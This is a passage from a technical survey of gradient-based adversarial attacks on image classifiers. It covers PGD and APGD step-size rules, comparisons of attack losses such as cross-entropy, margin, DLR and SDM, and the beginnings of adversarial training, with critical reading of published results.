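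The step size and the number of steps have to suit the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 with 40 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move a total of 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and took 7 or 20 steps of 2. An attack whose steps are too small can be weaker than FGSM. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, PGD with steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM's single full-sized step, and overtook it only once the steps reached 0.05. The study attributes this to the way its tabular data was normalised, but the arithmetic is the same for any data. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, which leaves two-thirds of a budget of 0.3 unused. The study recommends a step of ε divided by the number of steps. Starting from the original input, steps of that size reach the edge of the budget only if they all go in the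 same direction.

Running PGD for more steps or from more starting points finds more errors. Mądry and colleagues measured this on networks they had trained to resist PGD. The MNIST network's robust accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. It fell to 90.4% when the 40-step attack was restarted 20 times, and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

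For an L2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its signs, and projects by scaling the change down to fit the budget. For an L1 budget, the steepest step changes only one coordinate, which makes attacking an image slow. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the common compromise of changing the k coordinates with the largest gradients at once.

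Projection under L1 needs a short algorithm, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes. The algorithm moves every change toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, and chooses that amount so that the absolute values of the changes add up to the budget. With a budget of 0.3, the change (0.3, −0.2, 0.05) becomes (0.2, −0.1, 0). The smallest changes become zero, so L1 attacks tend to alter few pixels.

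The Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection. At each iteration it finds the best point in the budget for the linearised loss, which is the point the single-step formulas give, and moves part of the way towards it. Any point on the line between two allowed points is also allowed, so nothing needs clipping. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compared the method with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.37% of unaltered images correctly. With an L1 budget of 64/255, ten Frank–Wolfe iterations lowered accuracy to 92.08% by changing fewer than three values per image on average, while ten PGD steps lowered it to 94.19%.

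This comparison favored Frank–Wolfe. The PGD attack spread its tiny budget over almost all of the 3,072 values in each image, so it was evidently not taking the sparse steps that suit L1. The study's results for a vision transformer are even less useful, because the ten-iteration Frank–Wolfe accuracies are identical to those of the CIFAR-10 network, which looks like a copying error.

### A hundred thousand restarts

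Recomputing the gradient handles gentle curvature but doesn't guarantee finding the highest loss. A method that only moves uphill will stop at a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it, even if there is a much higher one elsewhere in the budget. For this reason, earlier researchers had considered finding the highest loss intractable and settled for the linear approximation.

To examine the maxima, Mądry and colleagues took five examples each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each example, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally trained networks and networks trained to resist PGD. For any one example and network, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers.

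The runs reached several distinct maxima. The final points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the changes to the original image were nearly perpendicular to each other. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

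From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only input gradients of the loss will find significantly better maxima than PGD does. Such attacks are called first-order because they use the slope of the loss but not its curvature. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, so testing it against PGD is enough to cover them all.

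Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might still exist. Their experiment could easily have missed one, because random restarts find a maximum only if at least one of them lands in its basin, the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to it. If the basin fills one part in 100,000 of the budget, 100,000 random starts will miss it 37% of the time. High-dimensional basins can be far smaller. If 20 pixels must each start in the correct half of their range, the basin fills less than a millionth of the budget, and 100,000 starts will miss it about 91% of the time.

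Runs that reach similar losses can still differ in their predictions. On the MNIST network, twenty restarts lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the digits the first run ended at a correctly classified point but another run found an error. The study also covers only one loss, cross-entropy, so it doesn't show what an attacker might find by climbing a different one.

### APGD and the choice of step size

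A fixed step can also keep overshooting a peak. If the earlier example uses steps of 0.04 instead of 0.025, the first step moves a from 0 past its peak to 0.04. The gradient there is negative, so the next step moves it back to 0, and it keeps alternating between these two values forever. A sign step stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, so it cannot settle on a peak that lies between two of its stopping points.

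Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose its own step size. They had found that the result of ordinary PGD depends heavily on this setting, and that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer seldom helps. Each APGD iteration computes

z = P(xₖ + η∇L(xₖ))

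xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

where P is the projection and η is the current step size. Under L∞, the signs of the gradient take the place of the gradient. The point z is where ordinary PGD would go. APGD goes three-quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous movement. This addition is momentum, which damps zigzags because movements in opposite directions partly cancel.

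The step size starts at 2ε, enough to carry a pixel from one edge of its range to the other. APGD reviews it at checkpoints, which come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the iterations. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since.

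After each halving of the step size, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. In the small example, ignoring momentum, three halvings from 0.04 are enough to reach the peak at a = 0.025. The best value of a goes from 0.04 to 0.02, stays there through the steps of 0.01, and reaches 0.025 with the first step of 0.005. APGD explores the budget with large steps in the long early phase, then refines the best point in the later phases. The user sets only the number of iterations. A longer run uses more of them to explore, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

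Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They ran every attack for the same number of iterations on 43 networks that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table shows how often APGD beat the fixed-step version that did best on the same network. It also gives average robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack. The fixed-step averages are for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best version.

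| Loss | Networks on which APGD won | Fixed-step PGD, average | APGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR, a rescaled margin loss | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD's advantage is consistent but small, between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points on average. It lost mainly on networks with masked gradients, where the crude step of 2ε worked best. Changing the loss made a larger difference. The fixed-step attack gained 4.4 points by maximizing the margin loss (the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit) instead of cross-entropy.

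These results bear on the first-order conjecture because APGD uses only gradients. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, it reached a higher cross-entropy than fixed-step PGD with momentum, whatever the number of iterations. So PGD had not been finding the best maxima that a first-order method can reach, although the gain in errors was small enough to dispute whether APGD's maxima were "significantly" better. Mądry and colleagues had also expected their guarantee to be even stronger against transfer attacks, which they classed with attacks that can only evaluate the classifier on chosen inputs. Square Attack uses no gradients and only evaluates the classifier, making random changes to the input and keeping those that help. Yet it cut the robust accuracy of their MNIST network to 88.56%, while the best of Croce and Hein's gradient attacks left it at 89.75%. A network's robust accuracy under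 PGD can therefore overstate its accuracy under other attacks, including attacks that have less information.

Researchers still use APGD in 2026. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, complain that gradient attacks have made little progress since APGD appeared. They blame the loss function rather than the optimization method, and their own attack goes back to fixed-size sign steps.

### Replacing the sign function

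APGD changes one step size for the whole image, while Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) give each pixel value its own in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. They note that taking the sign of a number is the same as dividing it by its absolute value. The L∞ PGD attack is therefore an ordinary projected gradient method in which each coordinate has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, determined only by the current gradient. The step size grows as the coordinate's gradient shrinks, which is why the attack can alternate around a peak and never settle.

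AdaGrad, a method developed for training models, divides each pixel's gradient by the root mean square of that pixel's gradients so far. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 3 at the first step and 0.1 at the second. The sign function turns both into 1. AdaGrad turns the first into 1 and the second into 0.047, so the pixel changes less as the slope levels off. AdaGrad also multiplies step t by 1/√t, which shortens later steps further.

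Tao and colleagues then combined this idea with MI-FGSM, a momentum attack from 2018. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of past gradients, each scaled to the same L1 norm, and takes the sign of that total. Their version, AdaMI, divides the total by a running root mean square of its own past values. They call the divisors an adaptive matrix because one can write them as a diagonal matrix.

AdaMI provably converges to the highest loss in the budget if the loss is concave there, meaning that it has the shape of a single dome. The argument for assuming concavity is that the budget is small. However, the landscape study by Mądry and colleagues suggests that the assumption is wrong. They found many separate maxima within a typical budget, with a dip in the loss between them, which a concave function cannot have. The proof therefore explains why AdaMI settles on one maximum, but does not show whether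 that maximum is the highest.

For the experiments, Tao and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images with ten steps and ε = 8/255, using the gradients of one network, ResNet-34. On that network there was almost nothing left to gain, since PGD already succeeded 98.7% of the time and MI-FGSM every time. The methods differed in how often these images transferred to other networks:

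| Attack | ResNet-34 (attacked) | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.7% | 20.5% | 20.6% |
| APGD | 99.6% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
| AdaGrad | 99.8% | 21.4% | 28.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| AdaMI | 100% | 38.4% | 51.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from momentum, and the adaptive matrix adds a few points. Adding the matrix also made the attack slower (23.8 seconds for AdaMI, compared with 20.9 for MI-FGSM), and the resulting images scored somewhat worse on a statistical measure of similarity to the originals. Croce and Hein built APGD to test the network it attacks, so its poor transfer to other networks is not a flaw for that purpose.

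### Following the path

An iterated attack produces a series of intermediate images, and some researchers hope to learn more from these than from the final image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20-step PGD paths for three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One network had ordinary training, and the other two were trained against PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. For each network, the study used 3,000 images that the network initially classified correctly, with one random starting point per image.

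Durgule's main conclusion is that the rise of the loss along the path does not indicate how robust a network is. The two PGD-trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, yet their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1, and the accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves.

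His measurements of the gradient's direction are more informative. He calculated the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Early in the attack it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1, but only 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. A cosine of 0.198 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees, and each step was only a quarter of ε. On such a network, the first gradient is a poor predictor of the right direction for even the second step, and it is less reliable still for a single step that uses the whole budget.

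### Cheaper gradients

Recomputing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network at every step, and two studies from 2026 try to avoid this. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, return to the linear view of 2014. They approximate the whole network near an input with a linear function, using the network's parameters and the pattern of active units in an ordinary forward pass. They then use this approximation to find adversarial inputs without computing any input gradient. The method is meant for very small changes to the input, for which the network behaves almost linearly.

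Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, estimate the gradient instead. They worked with language models, which turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, and their attack alters those numbers directly. The model's internal state partway through the forward pass contains some information about the input gradient. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from this state, then took a sign step along the prediction. The formula is specific to one model and one kind of input. In one configuration, an attacker would need to process about 1,300 to 2,100 inputs before the time saved made up for the time spent fitting the formula.

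On one of their models, FGSM succeeded on 12.6% of inputs with the true gradient and 6.8% with the predicted gradient. But the predicted version was so much faster that it produced 4.11 successes per second, compared with 0.65 for the true gradient. Iteration removed most of this advantage. Ten PGD steps with true gradients raised the success rate to 35.6%, while ten steps with predicted gradients lowered it to 3.9%. On a second model, ten steps with predicted gradients raised the success rate from 11.6% to 18.7%, but ten with true gradients raised it from 24.5% to 72.1%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors build up from one step to the next.

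## Choosing the loss for an attack

Szegedy, Goodfellow, Kurakin and their colleagues all used cross-entropy to attack networks. The networks had been trained with that loss, and the code to differentiate it already existed. But a loss that suits training can still mislead an attacker. In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks, changing the loss helped more than improving the step rule, which suggests that this happens often enough to matter.

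### A stand-in for the error count

An engineer wants to minimise the number of errors, which for a single example is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Like the label, this count jumps between values and has no useful slope. Gradient descent therefore needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which is usually required never to fall below the error count.

Cross-entropy meets this requirement once we divide it by ln 2. When the model errs, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true class, so the true class has at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2. When the model is right, the loss is at least 0. In both cases

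error ≤ L / ln 2.

If training brings the average cross-entropy down to 0.069, the error rate can be no higher than 10%.

An attacker gets no such guarantee, because raising an upper bound does not force up the thing underneath it. Suppose that a model has three classes, that the first is correct, and that two points within the budget produce these logits:

| Logits | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Label |
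|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.9, 1.9) | 0.356 | 1.03 | −0.1 | correct |
| (2.0, 2.1, −3) | 0.474 | 0.75 | 0.1 | wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first point and conclude that the model withstood the attack. The loss is high at that point because the two wrong classes share 64% of the probability, but neither is more probable than the correct class. An attacker who maximises the margin loss will choose the second point, which the model misclassifies.

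With K classes, a cross-entropy loss between ln 2 and ln K can occur whether the predicted label is right or wrong. Below ln 2, the true class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. Above ln K, the true class has less than 1/K. Since the K probabilities average 1/K, some other class must have more, so the label must be wrong. The ambiguous range is a single point for two classes, but it runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and up to 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. This ambiguity doesn't matter if an attacker can push the loss above ln K, but it does with small budgets and robust models, where the loss cannot rise that far.

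Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, made this a general objection to attacks on surrogate losses. Their most convincing evidence is a linear classifier small enough to solve exactly, for which maximizing cross-entropy misses an adversarial input. The classifier has two input features, x₁ and x₂, and the logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). At the input (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. Within an L2 distance of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97. The logits there are (0.2, 0, 0), so the label is still right. Moving the same distance diagonally to (0.57, −0.43) gives the logits (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the label is wrong, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

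No improvement to the search would help here, because extra steps, restarts and better step sizes would only bring the attacker more reliably to the point that the model classifies correctly. The example does not show how often real networks behave this way, and Robey and colleagues did not count such cases.

### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner had already compared losses in 2016, while developing attacks on a defence called defensive distillation. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they wanted the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, so they minimised

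‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ),

where f should be at most 0 exactly when the model predicts t. The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change, so the attacker looks for the smallest c that works. Carlini and Wagner searched for it in 20 rounds, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each coordinate. They tried seven versions of f on 1,000 MNIST cases, with these results:

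| Objective | Success, random target | Average L2 change | Success, hardest target | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| f₂: best rival's probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| f₃: a smoothed version of f₂ | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| f₄: how far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
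| f₅: a rescaled logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
| f₆: best rival's logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| f₇: a smoothed version of f₆ | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The objectives f₂, f₄ and f₆ never go below 0. The average changes include only successful attacks, so the low averages for f₂ and f₃ mean that attacks using them succeeded mainly on easy cases. The exact form of f₅ is uncertain because the printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

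Cross-entropy succeeded every time in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed. This contradicts their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven losses, although it did need changes about a quarter larger than f₆ did.

Their explanation concerns the balance between the two terms. Between an image and an adversarial version of it, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They put the average gradient at about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial one. The search needs a c of about a million to start moving. Once the gradient has grown, a constant that large makes the distance term negligible, and the search moves toward the target class regardless of the size of the change.

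This accounts well for f₄, where the average c was about a million. Carlini and Wagner say that a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but the logarithm gives the cross-entropy of an unlikely target a strong gradient from the start. A likelier cause of the extra distortion is that cross-entropy can be reduced by lowering the score of any rival class, and it keeps falling as the target's probability rises, even after the target has become the top class. With f₆, only the leading rival matters, and once the target overtakes it, the search minimizes only the distance term.

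Carlini and Wagner also compared three ways to keep every pixel between 0 and 1:

- Projected gradient descent clips the image after each step. This can confuse an optimiser with momentum, since the clipping moves the image without the optimiser's knowledge.
- Clipped gradient descent puts the clipping inside the objective. A pixel that has overshot the limit then has a gradient of zero and can get stuck there.
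- A change of variables writes each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and searches over w, which can be any number.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the third method always gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The slope shrinks from 0.5 at w = 0 to 0.005 at w = 3 but never reaches zero, so gradient steps can always move a pixel back from the edge of its range. Carlini and Wagner used this method in their L2 attack, although for f₆ it had no real advantage over projection. With random targets, the average change was 3.47 with the change of variables, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

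The loss in the finished attack is f₆ with an adjustable floor,

f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the search stops raising the target class's logit once it matches the highest of the other logits. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target's logit leads by κ, so the model misclassifies the input with more confidence. The untargeted version is the margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner.

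### Why confidence hides the gradient

Cross-entropy has a second weakness in untargeted attacks. By the chain rule, its input gradient is

∇xL = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, and we can regroup the terms as

∇xL = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y).

Each bracket is the gradient of one wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. Cross-entropy weights each of these gradients by the probability of its wrong class, whereas the margin loss gives the leading wrong class a weight of 1 and ignores the others. When the model is confident in the true class, all the cross-entropy weights are tiny. With two classes and a lead of 20 for the true logit, the weight is about 0.000000002.

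In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder an L∞ attack, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. But computers usually store the probabilities in single precision. With two classes, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the other by more than about 17, which removes the gradient term that lowers the true class's logit. At a lead of around 100, the other class's probability also rounds to 0. Every coordinate of the gradient and its sign is then zero, so the input stays at its starting point.

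To test this on a real network, Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and divided all its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant keeps the logits in the same order, so all four versions give every input the same label and have the same adversarial inputs. Yet with the original logits, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy achieved very little. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. On the unscaled model, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, close to the 81.30% on unaltered images, while APGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the logits' scale reduced it to 41.16%.

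*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes how Yu and colleagues traced overestimates of robustness to floating-point error and designed a loss, MIFPE, to reduce that error.

### A loss that ignores the scale

The margin loss does not fade as the model grows confident, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

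DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both differences equally, so the ratio stays the same. Like the margin loss, DLR is positive only when the model errs.

For the logits (2.0, 2.1, −3), DLR is 0.1/5.1 = 0.02, and for (2.0, 1.9, 1.9) it is −0.1/0.1 = −1. The attacker again chooses the error, but −1 is the lowest value DLR can take, even though the second output is very close to an error. The logits (2, 0, −3) are much farther from an error but give a higher value of −0.4. This happens because DLR ignores the scale of the logits. It gives (0.1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) the same value, so it cannot measure how close the classes are. Instead, it measures how close the runner-up is to the true class compared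 with the third class.

The version for a target class t has z_y − z_t in the numerator. With the original denominator, the loss would be −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third, regardless of the logits' values. Croce and Hein avoid this by replacing z_(3) with the average of the third and fourth largest logits.

APGD was strongest on average with DLR across the 43 networks in the comparison, about one point ahead of the margin loss and more than five points ahead of cross-entropy. DLR was also steadier than the margin loss, which did up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. Under L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

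The results behind these averages are very uneven. The next table gives robust accuracies for five CIFAR-10 networks, trained by Mądry and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Atzmon and colleagues, and Pang and colleagues. Each run had 100 iterations. Each image got one run with cross-entropy, five with DLR, and nine with targeted DLR, one for each wrong class.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
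|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

The choice of loss hardly matters on the first two networks, and on Mądry's, a single run with cross-entropy beat five runs with untargeted DLR. The last network has no robustness, but attacking it with cross-entropy makes it look almost invulnerable. An attacker cannot tell in advance which kind of network they face. Croce and Hein therefore combined APGD on cross-entropy and on targeted DLR with two attacks of other kinds to form AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

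The gradient of the margin loss is the difference between ∇z_i for the leading wrong class and ∇z_y for the true class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that if one of these terms is much larger than the other, it can steer the attack towards a point that the model still classifies correctly. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but weaker than cross-entropy on some networks. It also found that switching between losses during a run worked better than using one throughout. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39.

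### One wrong class at a time

The margin loss targets whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but that class may be unable to overtake the true class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input variable and three classes. One wrong class's score rises as the input increases but never overtakes the true class within the perturbation budget. The other's score rises as the input decreases and does overtake it. If PGD starts on the upper side, it moves to the upper edge of the allowed range and fails. With two random starts, it succeeds 75% of the time.

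The MultiTargeted attack chooses a different wrong class t at each restart and maximizes z_t − z_y for that class alone. For a linear model, this difference has no local maxima that fall short of the global one, so one run per wrong class is certain to find an error if one exists within the perturbation budget. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two starts found an error in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could beat the true class. The second figure is more relevant because good classifiers seldom have many wrong classes that can do so.

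The proof does not hold for deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples on which ordinary PGD does better. In practice, MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. It lowered the accuracy of their MNIST network to 88.36%, but carefully tuned ordinary PGD lowered it further, to 88.21%. Gowal and colleagues remark that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform about equally well on most models. They wrote this four years before Robey and colleagues made their argument, but it is still a fair objection to the suggestion that cross-entropy causes most weak attacks.

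Robey and colleagues propose nearly the same attack under the name BETA, for "best targeted attack". It runs gradient ascent on z_j − z_y separately for every wrong class j and keeps the result with the highest value. They prove that if the highest value anywhere in the budget is positive, the point that attains it is adversarial, and that otherwise the budget contains no adversarial input. Maximizing this smooth objective is therefore equivalent to solving the attacker's original problem. They present this as an advance on Gowal and colleagues' theorem because it holds for any network. However, that theorem guarantees that the search will find the maximum in a linear model, while Robey and colleagues' result establishes only what the maximum would mean, and gradient ascent on a deep network may still miss it.

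On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench, a public ranking, BETA with 30 steps per class left robust accuracies between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. Most of its strength seems to come from attacking one class at a time, since APGD with targeted DLR, which also does this and was also limited to 30 steps, matched BETA on one of the nine networks and was slightly stronger on the other eight. BETA also needs more computation as the number of classes grows. The amount is modest for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet would require 999 searches per image.

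The "non-zero-sum game" of the title concerns training. When engineers train a network on adversarial inputs, the attacker usually tries to raise the same cross-entropy that the defender tries to lower. Robey and colleagues argue that the defender should still lower cross-entropy, because a defender needs an upper bound, but that the attacker should raise the margin instead. In their experiments this prevented robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines late in training. Under ten steps of PGD, a conventionally trained network's accuracy fell from 46.74% at its best to 39.90% at the end of training, while their network's fell from 45.67% to 45.39%. Their network was no more robust than the conventional one at its best, and it took much longer to train. The size of the conventional network's decline is also in doubt, because APGD, normally the stronger attack, left it at 42.62%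 at the end of training. Robey's later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes the same case for separate objectives.

In a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner's loss can make the prediction alternate between two other classes without reaching the target. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which APGD used this loss to push a CIFAR-10 image toward class 7. The attack lowered the score of class 8 until class 9 led, then lowered class 9 until class 8 led again, and class 7 never got ahead. On one defended network, 226 of 512 images had at least one budget at which the prediction switched to the same class ten or more times.

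Their minimal-difference (MD) loss pushes down all the classes ahead of the target together. The attacker minimises

Σ_i max(0, z_i + δ − z_t),

where δ is a tiny constant that deals with ties. Suppose the target's logit is 1.0 and its rivals have 1.4, 1.3 and 0.5. Ignoring δ, the loss is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, and its gradient lowers the first two rivals and leaves the third alone. Carlini and Wagner's loss is 0.4 and lowers only the first. On seven CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 16/255, APGD found between 0.6% and 4.5% more adversarial inputs with the MD loss than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and Carlini and Wagner's loss.

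Lin and colleagues then also built the budget into the loss. Their constrained gradient descent (CGD) lets the image exceed the budget for a while, instead of clipping it after every step, and penalizes the squared overshoot more strictly as the attack goes on. CGD found slightly more adversarial inputs than APGD with the MD loss and ran 11% to 19% faster, but its settings were chosen separately for some of the networks, while APGD ran without tuning. Each of the five attacks, including APGD with plain cross-entropy, found some adversarial inputs that the other four missed.

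### High loss without an error

Liu and colleagues, who introduced the SDM attack in a May 2026 paper, give a real counterpart to the three-class example. They show two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. The first is classified correctly, with a probability of 30% for the true class and 20% for its nearest rival, and has a cross-entropy of 1.196. The second is misclassified, with 35% for the true class and 57% for a rival, but its cross-entropy is only 1.057. Liu and colleagues call inputs like the first "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

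Liu and colleagues also estimated how common these cases are. On a ResNet-18 trained against PGD, they found 190 images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed but an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss succeeded. The altered images from the failed PGD attacks had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than those from the successful attacks. Across several networks and comparison attacks, the rate was 1.5% to 3% of images. Cross-entropy looks less deficient in their measurements on a ResNet-34. Carlini and Wagner's loss succeeded where PGD with cross-entropy failed on 1.57% of the images, and the reverse happened on 1.84%.

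SDM, short for sequential difference maximization, aims to maximise P_τ − P_y, where P_y is the probability of the true class and P_τ that of the leading wrong class. This is the untargeted form of f₂, which failed so often in 2016, and *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) had already revived it in an attack that first climbs the two probability terms separately and then climbs their difference. SDM also works in stages. The first stage only lowers P_y. Each later stage n climbs a ratio which, while the model is still right, comes to

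−(P_y − P_τ) / (P_τ − P_n),

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. P_n is the nth largest probability. In the second stage P_n is the same as P_τ, so the denominator is just that constant, and the sign step makes the stage equivalent to climbing P_τ − P_y. From the third stage on, the ratio works much as DLR does, but with probabilities. If the three largest are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, its value in the third stage is −0.5. If the third falls to 0.15 and the other two each rise by 0.05, the gap between them is unchanged but the ratio rises to −0.2. The attack thus takes probability from the minor classes and makes it available to the leading wrong one.

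Liu and colleagues tested SDM on ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the average success rates were 49.3% for PGD, 50.1% for APGD, 52.5% for Carlini and Wagner's loss and 54.3% for SDM. Liu and colleagues stress the gains of four to five points over PGD and APGD, but switching to Carlini and Wagner's loss, which dates from 2016, achieves more than half of each gain. AutoAttack did slightly better than SDM, at 54.6%, but used about five or six times as much computation.

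SDM's advantage also disappears at large budgets. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, APGD beats SDM by 92.93% to 92.63% at ε = 16/255 and keeps a small lead at 20/255 and 24/255, although they report that SDM was strongest at every budget. A plausible reason is that a large budget lets the attacker push the cross-entropy of many images past the ambiguous range, which ends at ln 10, and any loss above that means an error. SDM also needs a schedule of cycles, stages and steps, which Liu and colleagues chose by trial on some of the same datasets and defences they used to evaluate it. They warn that a new network or dataset may need a different schedule.

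## Training a model against gradient ascent

Once an attack can find inputs that a network gets wrong, an engineer can add them to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013, but their L-BFGS search was too slow to use on a large scale. FGSM needs only one input gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial inputs at every training step. They minimised a mixed objective,

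½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇xL), y).

The first half of the training objective is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss after an FGSM step against the current parameters. Each round of this method, called adversarial training, changes the input to raise the loss, then changes the parameters to lower it.

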